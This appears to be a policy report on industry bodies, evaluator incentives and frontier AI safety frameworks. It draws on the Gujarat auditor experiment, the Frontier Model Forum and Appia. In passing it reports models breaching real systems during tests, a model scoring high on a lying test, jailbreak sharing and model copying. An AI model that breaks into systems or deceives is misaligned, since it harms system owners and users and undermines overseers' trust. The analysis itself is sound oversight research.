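| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
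| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants they had been assigned to. This suggests that the old system made auditors dishonest, not that the new one attracted more honest auditors.

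Plants with assigned auditors also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the other group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved severe penalties mainly for large violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. Neither of the two government bodies that test AI can stop a release, so honest evaluators might have less effect there.

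Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't be certain which of them mattered. The accuracy bonuses probably helped, because auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the bonuses began. The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

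The experiment is directly relevant to whether each AI developer should hire its own evaluator, since developers such as OpenAI have chosen their own outside evaluators. Gujarat's licensing rules and time limits did not make up for the plant's power to choose its auditor, so similar rules might not be enough for AI either. Evaluators that work without a fee, as Transluce does, have less of a conflict of interest, but they may still want the developer to invite them back.

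AI evaluators are unlikely to be as dishonest as Gujarat's auditors were. Many of those auditors sold a cheap document that the regulator hardly read, whereas an organisation like METR would lose most of its influence if anyone caught it inventing results. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation gives auditors better incentives in a concentrated market, but add that recent American experience shows reputation isn't enough without oversight. Pressure on AI evaluators is more likely to lead to a narrower investigation or milder wording than to invented numbers.

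The Gujarat system would need some changes to work for AI. An evaluator can spend months learning how a developer's systems work, so a new random assignment every year would waste a lot of effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. The checkers would need the same access to the model as the first evaluator, and they would have to run agent tests several times.

A shared body could run this system without writing any safety standards. It would only need to collect the money, assign the evaluators and pay for repeat tests, while each developer kept its own framework and in-house testing. Developers would delegate less than Responsible Care's members formally did, and the evidence that this system works is considerably better than the evidence for Responsible Care. But the Gujarat plants didn't volunteer, since the regulator told them by letter that the new rules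 applied to them, and the state's industry had previously gone to court to try to abolish audits.

### Ratings that the borrower pays for

Many credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, on a much larger scale, because they charge the companies whose debt they rate. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of the problem. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. They disagreed more where the agency paid by borrowers appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency, both of which assessed complicated bundles of debt. The team that monitored the debt was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

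Neither study was a randomised experiment, so this evidence is weaker than that from Gujarat. But rating agencies are big and well known, and these results suggest that their prominence doesn't fully protect their ratings from commercial pressure.

This pressure could be worse in frontier AI because there are so few developers. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year and could withstand losing one. An AI evaluator with five possible clients would lose a fifth of its market if it offended one. Payment from a common pool would protect the evaluator from any single developer, but not from all the developers acting together if they controlled the pool.

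### Theory and evidence in a very small industry

Responsible Care partly fits two of the theories of shared bodies. Large companies joined most often, as the free-riding theory predicts, and so did dirty ones, as adverse selection predicts when a body checks very little. But contrary to the free-riding theory, members didn't outperform the companies that supposedly relied on them, and contrary to adverse selection, King and Lenox found no sign that cleaner companies were leaving to protect their reputations. The association's reluctance to punish members fits DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model of lax enforcement, but competition law also limits the penalties an association can impose. None of these studies tests whether large companies use strict rules to drive out small ones.

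In Lerner and Tirole's model, a certifier is useful to a company only if users believe it. Hardly anyone in Gujarat believed the audits, but plants bought them anyway because a plant that submitted none could lose its water and electricity. A legal duty to have an audit can therefore remove the reason to buy a credible one. If a law required AI audits but let developers freely choose their auditors, those audits could be less informative than voluntary ones, which a developer has little reason to commission unless outsiders will believe them.

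There are fewer than ten leading AI developers, and customers and journalists already know each of them by name. A careless developer would therefore find it harder to hide behind membership of an industry programme than a chemical company among 1,500 would. Customers and journalists know much less about models that a developer uses only internally, so membership could still hide carelessness there.

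Researchers will also struggle to measure whether a shared body for AI works. The chemical studies needed more than a hundred members, many more non-members and public emissions data. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join at the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare them with.

Checking the evaluators is more practical. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and evaluators report 20 results for each model, or 400 in total. A shared body that repeated a fifth of those tests would make 80 checks a year. About 23 of the checks would expose a false result if evaluators were as unreliable as the auditors that Gujarat's plants hired, and about four would if they were as reliable as the auditors assigned to the plants. Errors in results for the same model are likely to occur together, so the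 body might need a second year of checks to be sure of the difference.

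## What frontier developers share through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a shared body for frontier AI developers, in July 2023. No law requires developers to join the Forum or give it anything, so its record shows what competing developers choose to share.

### Members, money and control

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, bringing it to six members. It still had the same six in June 2026, when its director testified to Congress, according to the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member.

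For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company whose best model is most of a year behind the leaders could therefore still qualify.

Applicants must also meet the safety conditions in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations, take part in the Forum's workshops and help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years. These conditions probably deter the most careless applicants, but they don't include inspection after a company joins, so a member that later weakened its reviews could probably keep its place.

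Forum members must have the resources to build or deploy frontier models at scale, so most small developers are ineligible. The Forum's record therefore can't show whether small companies would delegate more than large ones.

Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists one board member from each company, most of whom work in policy or public affairs. In 2023 the founders promised an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*, but the annual report doesn't list one. At GIFCT, the platforms' counter-terrorism body, governments and civil society groups at least sit on an advisory committee.

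The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It spent 61% of its 2025 budget on programmes and 35% on administration, compared with 55% and 42% the year before. The annual report doesn't give a staff number, but at $250,000 per person, the entire 2025 revenue would pay for only 12 people.

If the six members paid equal fees in 2025, each paid about $500,000. That is roughly a quarter of the cost of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. It is also a small sum for a large developer, which would lose as much from a six-hour delay at the $2 million a day assumed earlier. Membership doesn't delay releases, because the Forum has no part in approving them. Members save little money by joining, since they keep their own testing teams. They join mainly for credibility and for help with shared risks.

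### A channel for warnings

An information-sharing agreement, which all members had signed by March 2025, covers the most sensitive material they have agreed to share. Reaching it took 20 months from the Forum's founding, partly because the companies' experts and lawyers had to settle what members could share and what legal protection they needed. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information. The table's last column is an assessment of what a company risks by sharing each one.

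| Category | Examples | What the sharing company reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Ways around a model's safeguards; tampering with training data | That its own model has a weakness |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods and the traces they leave | Little about its own models |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons or cyberattacks; a model's ability to act on its own | How advanced its models are |

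Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. A member can therefore read the others' warnings without sending any of its own. The Forum has six members, so the others would probably notice, but it has not announced any penalty.

Before the agreement, the Forum had tried briefings on work that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. It did the same for OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

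By February 2026 members had gone further and shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a good or bad purpose. The update states that members shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, but none of its examples is clearly a warning about a dangerous new capability. It doesn't describe a weakness that anyone fixed because of a warning. It also doesn't give the number of warnings members sent, whereas GIFCT publishes figures on its activity.

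The best-known use of the channel concerns adversarial distillation, a form of model copying in which a company collects a large number of answers from a competitor's model without permission and trains its own model on them. According to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*, the copy can reach up to 80–90% of the original's performance with much less computing power. The Forum published a brief on the problem in February 2026. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share their methods of detecting Chinese copying, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that relies on a Bloomberg report.

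Copying is partly a safety problem. The Forum's director told Congress that a copied model gains the original's capabilities but not its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If the copier releases the model openly, anyone can misuse it. But copying also takes customers from the original developer, so members would have a good reason to cooperate even if they didn't care about safety. Their work on copying therefore doesn't show that they would cooperate as readily on a danger that mainly harmed people outside the industry. Responsible Care had a weaker record on pollution than on accidents, which is a reason for doubt.

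The channel also does not replace reporting to governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as a way to pool knowledge about risks, which can include informally briefing an agency on early test results. Under the Forum's definition, incident reporting happens within a set time after something has gone wrong, and information usually goes only from the company to an authority. A member that warns its competitors about an incident may therefore still have to file separate reports in California and New York.

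The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This would help most with jailbreaks, since an attacker blocked by one company can move to another company's model. But it may be harder to arrange, because non-members haven't met the Forum's conditions and members may trust them less.

### Paying outsiders to write tests

Developers have also pooled money for research through the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 and is worth $12 million. The four founding companies contributed, as did the Packard and McGovern foundations, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The annual report doesn't list how much each gave, so the companies' contribution could be well below $12 million.

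The fund's first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biology tests, other dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by models. A second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on topics including cybersecurity and AI agents. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first, and the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum now plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research.

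One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio wrote. Its 322 questions, some with microscope images, measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but was withholding them until a review determined whether publishing them would be dangerous.

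These projects are the closest the Forum has come to joint testing. Several developers helped pay for a test, outside specialists wrote it, and each company can run it on its own models. The cost figures support this division of labour. But a developer gives up very little by using a shared test this way, because it can still choose how to run the test, keep the result private and release the model whatever the score.

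### Shared advice

The Frontier Model Forum's most visible output is advice. Its *Publications* lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports released by the end of July 2026. These come from groups working on biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks. By mid-2026 the Forum had added a group on nuclear risks.

The biology group meets every two months with experts from inside and outside the companies. It has produced a common vocabulary for biology tests and a brief on when a model's abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Another brief sorts test information into what developers should make public, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. These categories could help any joint testing body decide what to publish, since releasing every detail of a failed biology test might help someone misuse the model.

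The technical reports cover how to carry out the main parts of a safety framework, from testing a model's capabilities to using outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. The Forum is not the only reason developers publish frameworks, since at least twice as many developers as it has members published one after the Seoul commitments.

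In autumn 2026 the Forum moved closer to writing a standard when it released a common scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. The scale combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad a range of tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A short text that anyone could paste in to get working attack code would rank far above a trick that takes an expert weeks and yields little of practical use. Without a common scale, two companies could rate the same jailbreak differently and fix less serious problems first.

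Anthropic had already published an early draft of a similar scale, developed with partner companies. This sequence resembles the mixed system that did best in Farrell and Saloner's model. The Forum's scale is still provisional. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments until 21 December 2026, and the Forum is still testing whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly. Five members gave statements supporting the launch, but Meta did not. No rating obliges a company to fix a jailbreak by a certain date or to withdraw a model.

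### What members keep for themselves

The Forum's mandate covers good practice and support for standards, research, and the exchange of information. It does not include testing or certifying members' models, publishing whether members follow the Forum's advice, or punishing those that don't, and the Forum does none of these things. It resembles GIFCT much more than INPO, the nuclear operators' institute.

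This limited role could reflect what is easy to share. Competitors learn almost nothing about a company's models from a description of a good audit, but they may learn from a test result how far ahead the company is. Alignment methods, the techniques that make a model follow its developer's intentions, can also make it a better product, so sharing them could help competitors. The table compares these obstacles with what the Forum has done.

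| Practice | Likely obstacle to sharing | What the Forum has done |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Small, since methods reveal little about a model | Published a report on outside assessments |
| Red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave | Small to moderate, since results expose weaknesses that competitors often share | Shared collections of jailbreaks and wrote a severity scale |
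| Incident reports | Moderate, since an admission could be used in court | Explained how reports to authorities differ from voluntary warnings |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Large, since results reveal how advanced a model is | Funded tests, agreed terms and prepared some test data |
| Alignment methods | Large, since they may have commercial value | Funded research and published a brief on monitoring a model's reasoning |
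| Cybersecurity | Large, since details of a company's defences help attackers | Published basic practices and shared warnings about threats |

Red-teaming is well suited to sharing through the Frontier Model Forum. Members have shared actual jailbreaks, which are more useful to a competitor than general advice. Audits are less suited to it because, although they are easy to write about, the Forum has not arranged any for its members.

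The Forum has done some of its most practical work on cybersecurity, which is the biggest surprise because security information should be hard to share. Developers may be willing to share warnings about attackers because these reveal much less than descriptions of their own defences. The Forum's published security advice consists mostly of established measures, such as access controls and constant monitoring. Developers have similarly been willing to share the questions used in capability tests, but there is no public sign that they routinely exchange answers before a release.

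The Forum could become a stronger body. Its revenue rose by half in a year, and its work has moved from a 2023 brief explaining what red-teaming is to a method for comparing particular jailbreaks. It has also built legal and technical arrangements that a stricter body could reuse. INPO also gained more authority only after several years.

There are also good reasons to think members want the Forum to stay weak. They control its board and its income, and after more than three years they have not given it authority over any model release. They face less pressure from regulators and from each other's accidents than INPO's members do. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, so it is unlikely to campaign for a law that would give it more power.

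Legal uncertainty is another possible explanation. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export law, and said that guidance on model copying would be especially valuable. If the law is the main obstacle, clearer rules should lead members to share more sensitive material; if little changes, the companies' own reluctance is probably the better explanation. He also urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, arguing that trusted relationships take time to build. That is true, but his advice also favours the organisation he runs.

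Government testers and OpenAI's outside evaluators already receive some very sensitive material, but the developers have not yet given such material to a body that their competitors control. This suggests that a joint testing body would have a better chance with its own staff and strict secrecy than with employees borrowed from its members.

### The Appia Foundation

Some developers also do part of their standards work in a much broader group. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, launched the Appia Foundation to write open specifications for assessing AI. Appia's 13 initial members included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Siemens, Mastercard, the testing company Nemko and the AI insurer Armilla (Linux Foundation, 2026). Anthropic, Amazon and Meta were not among them.

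The Appia Foundation's task is to turn existing standards and legal duties into criteria that an assessor can check. It describes one set of specifications for what an organisation must do and another for how an assessor evaluates it. Members write the specifications in working groups, and anyone can use them for free. Appia doesn't claim any regulatory authority, and meeting its criteria doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the law. It has not yet decided whether to run its own assessment schemes.

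A company would only have to show that its own part of a system meets the criteria. If a hospital bought a scheduling assistant built on a Google model, Google could provide evidence about the model and the assistant's maker about its own software. Google could then reuse its evidence for every other product built on the same model. UL was useful for much the same reason, and Nemko Digital compares Appia's work to the published standards behind safety marks on electrical goods. Insurers have an interest similar to the one they had in 1890s Chicago. Armilla's chief executive said at the launch that AI systems become more insurable when assessors can check them against credible, shared criteria.

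Through Appia, frontier developers can write assessment criteria together without showing competitors an unreleased model. OpenAI writes in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it wants assessors in different countries to be able to rely on each other's work. Besides Appia, OpenAI takes part in at least eight standards groups and industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum. A developer with that many options can take a proposal to whichever group is most sympathetic, much as the product owners in Lerner and Tirole's model choose among certifiers.

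Appia is still drafting its specifications, and most of its members use or supply ordinary business AI. Its director, Craig Shank, introduced it by discussing decisions on loans, schools and jobs, which have little to do with pathogens or models that escape control. Appia also depends on other bodies to set the underlying requirements. INCITS, an American IT standards committee, was working in May 2026 to standardise how developers manage frontier risks. Until a body such as INCITS settles which capabilities are too dangerous and what safeguards they require, Appia will have few frontier safety rules to turn into tests.

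## How much the companies' own frameworks and outside tests differ

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum still writes its own safety framework and negotiates its own terms with outside testers. If the frameworks are nearly the same, developers would lose little by adopting a shared standard. If they differ because the companies' models and products differ, a shared standard might fit some companies badly.

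Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025, but only twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every framework that METR studied for the report's first edition in 2024 used capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. Developers have also borrowed from each other. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced the criteria OpenAI uses to choose which risks to track.

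However, similar frameworks can have the same gaps, so *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from other industries, such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

### Rules on biological weapons

The table compares the main biological and chemical weapons thresholds in OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

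| | Threshold | How the company tests for it | Safeguards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical education make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | It doesn't fix the tests in advance, but publishes its evidence in a risk report every three to six months | Filters on dangerous requests, exemptions only for trusted users, constant searches for jailbreaks, security against theft | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
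| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Automated tests with preset warning scores, then deeper studies if needed | Protection against misuse before release, and security controls | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google | The model helps people with low to medium resources in a way that adds expected harm on a severe scale | "Early warning" tests with alert thresholds | A written safety case before public release, and security against theft | An "appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't name |

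All three thresholds describe roughly the same danger, and none contains a number. If a new model raised the share of novices who can complete the core laboratory tasks from 6% to 12%, each company would have to judge whether that was "significant" or "meaningful", and two of them could disagree in good faith. OpenAI's preset scores reduce this ambiguity a little, but its safety group also weighs other evidence. Anthropic thinks it is too early to specify tests in detail, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

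The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 for a higher threshold on novel weapons. These choices probably matter little now, because current models are far ahead of all three baselines.

A more important difference is how each company treats its competitors' models. Suppose 6% of novices succeed without AI, 19% with a rival's poorly protected public model, and 20% with a company's new model. The new model adds 14 percentage points to the baseline but only one point to what anyone can already do with the rival's model. Google can count the rival's weak safeguards as a reason to accept the release. OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only if it confirms what the rival has done, announces the change, doesn't meaningfully raise the overall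 risk, and stays more protective than the rival. If Anthropic relies heavily on this argument, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

One careless developer can therefore weaken the protections at the others, so the risk is shared. A standard that bound every developer would remove much of the excuse for weakening them. Google writes that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic goes further and says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that standards bodies or auditors could do this by voluntary agreement until governments arrange it. Its proposal would also spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

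These are unusually clear endorsements of delegating standard-setting. They are also convenient, because each company gets a reason to do less until the others join. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to keep its models' risks acceptably low regardless of what its competitors did. It now separates the safeguards it will adopt on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry.

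Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) used a simpler rule based on a test score. Its example limit was 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists average 22.1%. Outsiders can check a score more easily than they can judge whether a model gives "meaningful" help, but the rule's usefulness depends on how well the test measures the risk.

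xAI has since relied more on outside rules. It wrote its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) to comply with California's law, and the June 2026 version follows the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice.

### Different thresholds for the same risk

Anthropic and OpenAI both define their thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research partly by how fast progress becomes. Anthropic would cross its threshold if it saw or expected progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. OpenAI would cross its highest threshold if developing a new generation of models took a fifth as long as in 2024, and that pace lasted for several months. If AI tripled the pace at both companies, Anthropic would cross its threshold but OpenAI might not. Google's threshold requires progress to accelerate "substantially" and gives no number.

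OpenAI's rule isn't necessarily weaker, because crossing its highest threshold means halting development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's plan instead consists of measures such as logging all critical development work and getting an outside review of its risk reports. OpenAI also has a lower threshold that requires tighter security. But the companies' products don't obviously explain the difference between double and five times, since both companies train general-purpose models and use them in their own research.

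The frameworks differ even more on cyberattacks. OpenAI has two thresholds, and a model reaches the higher one if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Google has one threshold. It recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches it, because defenders can also use AI and stricter measures would slow innovation. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

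After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its own had breached real systems during tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the gap can't be because Anthropic's models are harmless. Anthropic limits its policy to the risks it considers most catastrophic and handles some legal duties in other documents, which may partly explain the gap.

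OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is a cleaner test because it involves only one company. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, has a section on harmful manipulation. Both documents cover broadly the same models, so product differences can't explain why only one includes the risk.

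Real differences between products mainly affect how a company tests and protects its models. OpenAI's framework requires testers to consider what access an attacker would have. If the company plans to release a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, testers should try retraining the model to bring out dangerous abilities. A company that releases weights also can't count on tightening its safeguards later. A pathogen could do the same harm whether or not people can download the model. Developers could therefore use the same thresholds and let each company choose its safeguards and much of its test set-up.

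Safeguards can also cost far more than the tests that a shared body would save on. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). At that rate, a company would pay another $200 million for every $1 billion of computing it monitored, or about 100 times the cost of the laboratory trial with 153 novices.

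### Rules that change quickly

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between late February and early July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of Google's policy since May 2024. A typical internet standard took more than two years to get through the IETF, so a shared body working at that speed would have missed most of these revisions.

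Some of the changes look like ordinary learning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. But a company can also change a rule just as it becomes inconvenient. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its Astra model might have reached the critical cyber threshold and that the company was rewriting the framework containing that threshold. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, since OpenAI also paused some of its training and its 2025 framework had said an update would come before any model reached a critical level. However, OpenAI itself decides what the new rules will be.

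Developers also interpret their own rules. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several disputes over these interpretations. Gallagher writes about the work of the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classified it as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics argued that under OpenAI's framework, this classification required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also act on their own for long periods. The critics' reading is closer to the text, since the list of required safeguards contains no such condition. But the accompanying description of the risk does mention long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's reading has some support. No outside body could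 settle the question before the release.

xAI's rule was clearer. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a bigger danger with agents that write code. xAI's defence was an appeal to company-specific risk, which can be a good reason for an exception. The trouble is that the company asking for the exception also granted it.

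Google had promised to test any update that added meaningful new abilities. In February 2026 its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the older model's safety tests still applied, then later said that Google had run more. Google may well have tested Deep Think properly, but outsiders had no results to examine.

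Strict rules can also distort a company's own tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, says the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. A shared tester would be under less of this pressure, because the results wouldn't delay a product of its own.

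### What outside testers could see and publish

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute compared outside testing at eight developers in November 2025. Much of its information comes from the companies' own survey answers. The table shows four of the eight developers.

| Company and model | Outside testers named | Most open version shared | Longest unbroken access before release | Who could publish |
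|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research | Early versions; safeguards not stated | Not stated | Testers, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, SecureBio and AISI | Without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks | Testers, freely for tests of the released model but with approval for earlier ones |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | With safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's staff wrote the reports |
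| xAI, Grok 4 | None | Without safety training or filters | More than five weeks | Testers, after company review |

The institute found no information about outside testing of Meta's Llama 4, or of the models it examined from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, reported letting its testers run unlimited queries and publish without approval after release.

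xAI offered longer access than OpenAI, but it named no testers, so nobody could ask them what they had found. OpenAI named nine and METR published a full report, but the outside tests finished only after OpenAI had put the model into broad internal use. xAI said its own outside tests finished before that point.

The results are hard to compare even where two companies used the same tester. AISI examined GPT-5 for cyber, biological and chemical abilities, but examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of misalignment, so its results don't show which model was more dangerous in biology. This difference results from separate agreements and probably has little to do with the models themselves. The European code sets some common terms. It asks companies to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, and not to store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. Developers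 and evaluators can still disagree about what is adequate.

In 2026 some outsiders began to examine the companies as well as their models, though on different terms at each company. OpenAI is bringing evaluators inside the company, but it approves who they are and can ask for redactions. Anthropic plans to give reviewers a nearly complete copy of its risk report and ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers can't disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic's policy requires a full review only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.

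METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and publicly questioned its method while accepting that the risk was low, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. xAI appears to have moved less toward outside review. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) presents the company's own assessments of weapons, cyber and manipulation risks.

The companies also have different financial arrangements with outside testers. Google DeepMind pays its testers for their time, whereas Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI. Anthropic doesn't require reviewers to work for free, but it bars organisations with a financial stake in the company and wants to avoid those that rely completely on AI developers for their income and standing.

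A shared testing body could fail Anthropic's condition for independence if its members supplied all its income and could leave whenever they liked, even if no single developer controlled it. Grants from foundations or governments would help, as would fees that members had to pay for several years regardless of test results.

### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) separates three jobs an outside assessor can do. The first is to confirm the developer's work. An assessor might repeat a test in which a model narrowly stayed below a threshold, or check whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. Repeating a test can expose scoring errors or show that a small change in wording produces a very different result. A repeat test requires almost the same version of the model and full records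 of the original test, which developers may not want to hand over.

The second job, which the Forum calls robustness, is to test the same safety claim by a different method. The assessor chooses the method and may try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. A shared body could probably do this best, because it could put every member's model through the same procedure. The Forum admits that its members often differ in what they want from outside assessors and how they use them. It adds that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare.

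The third is supplementation, in which outsiders add expertise or staff that the developer lacks. They may design a custom test in a specialised field or help during a busy period before a release. Their role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's. Supplementation suits company-specific risks well, but a developer that lists a contractor among its outside testers can make its models look more independently tested than they are.

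Developers may need less of this help as their own tools improve. Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, has had hundreds of participants. The company aimed to build an in-house method that could match or beat all of them together against its filters for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself, so this is weaker evidence than an independent comparison. If the result holds up, large developers will need outsiders less for their skill at finding jailbreaks and more for their independence.

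### Internal audit

A developer that wants stronger checks without a shared body could set up an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, so that the managers it examines can't suppress its findings. Banks and listed companies usually have one. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out the options for frontier developers and compare three levels of audit. They suggest that internal audit could fill a gap, because outside evaluators mostly test models and seldom examine how the company makes decisions or uses its models internally.

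| What the auditors examine | Example | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour | Fast | High |
| The systems around it | Whether access controls and monitoring work in daily use | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release | Slowly | Low |

Developers release a major model about every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. A yearly audit of one model would therefore cover about one release in three, while a yearly audit of the rules for approving releases could remain useful for all of them. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, with a permanent chief auditor inside the company and outside specialists for particular jobs. The chief auditor could see the most sensitive material, while the specialists would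 see only what they needed for their work.

Internal audit has big advantages over a shared body. It can examine risks that exist only at one company, such as weak internal security, and the developer doesn't have to show an unreleased model to anyone connected with its rivals. It can also take place before a model is released.

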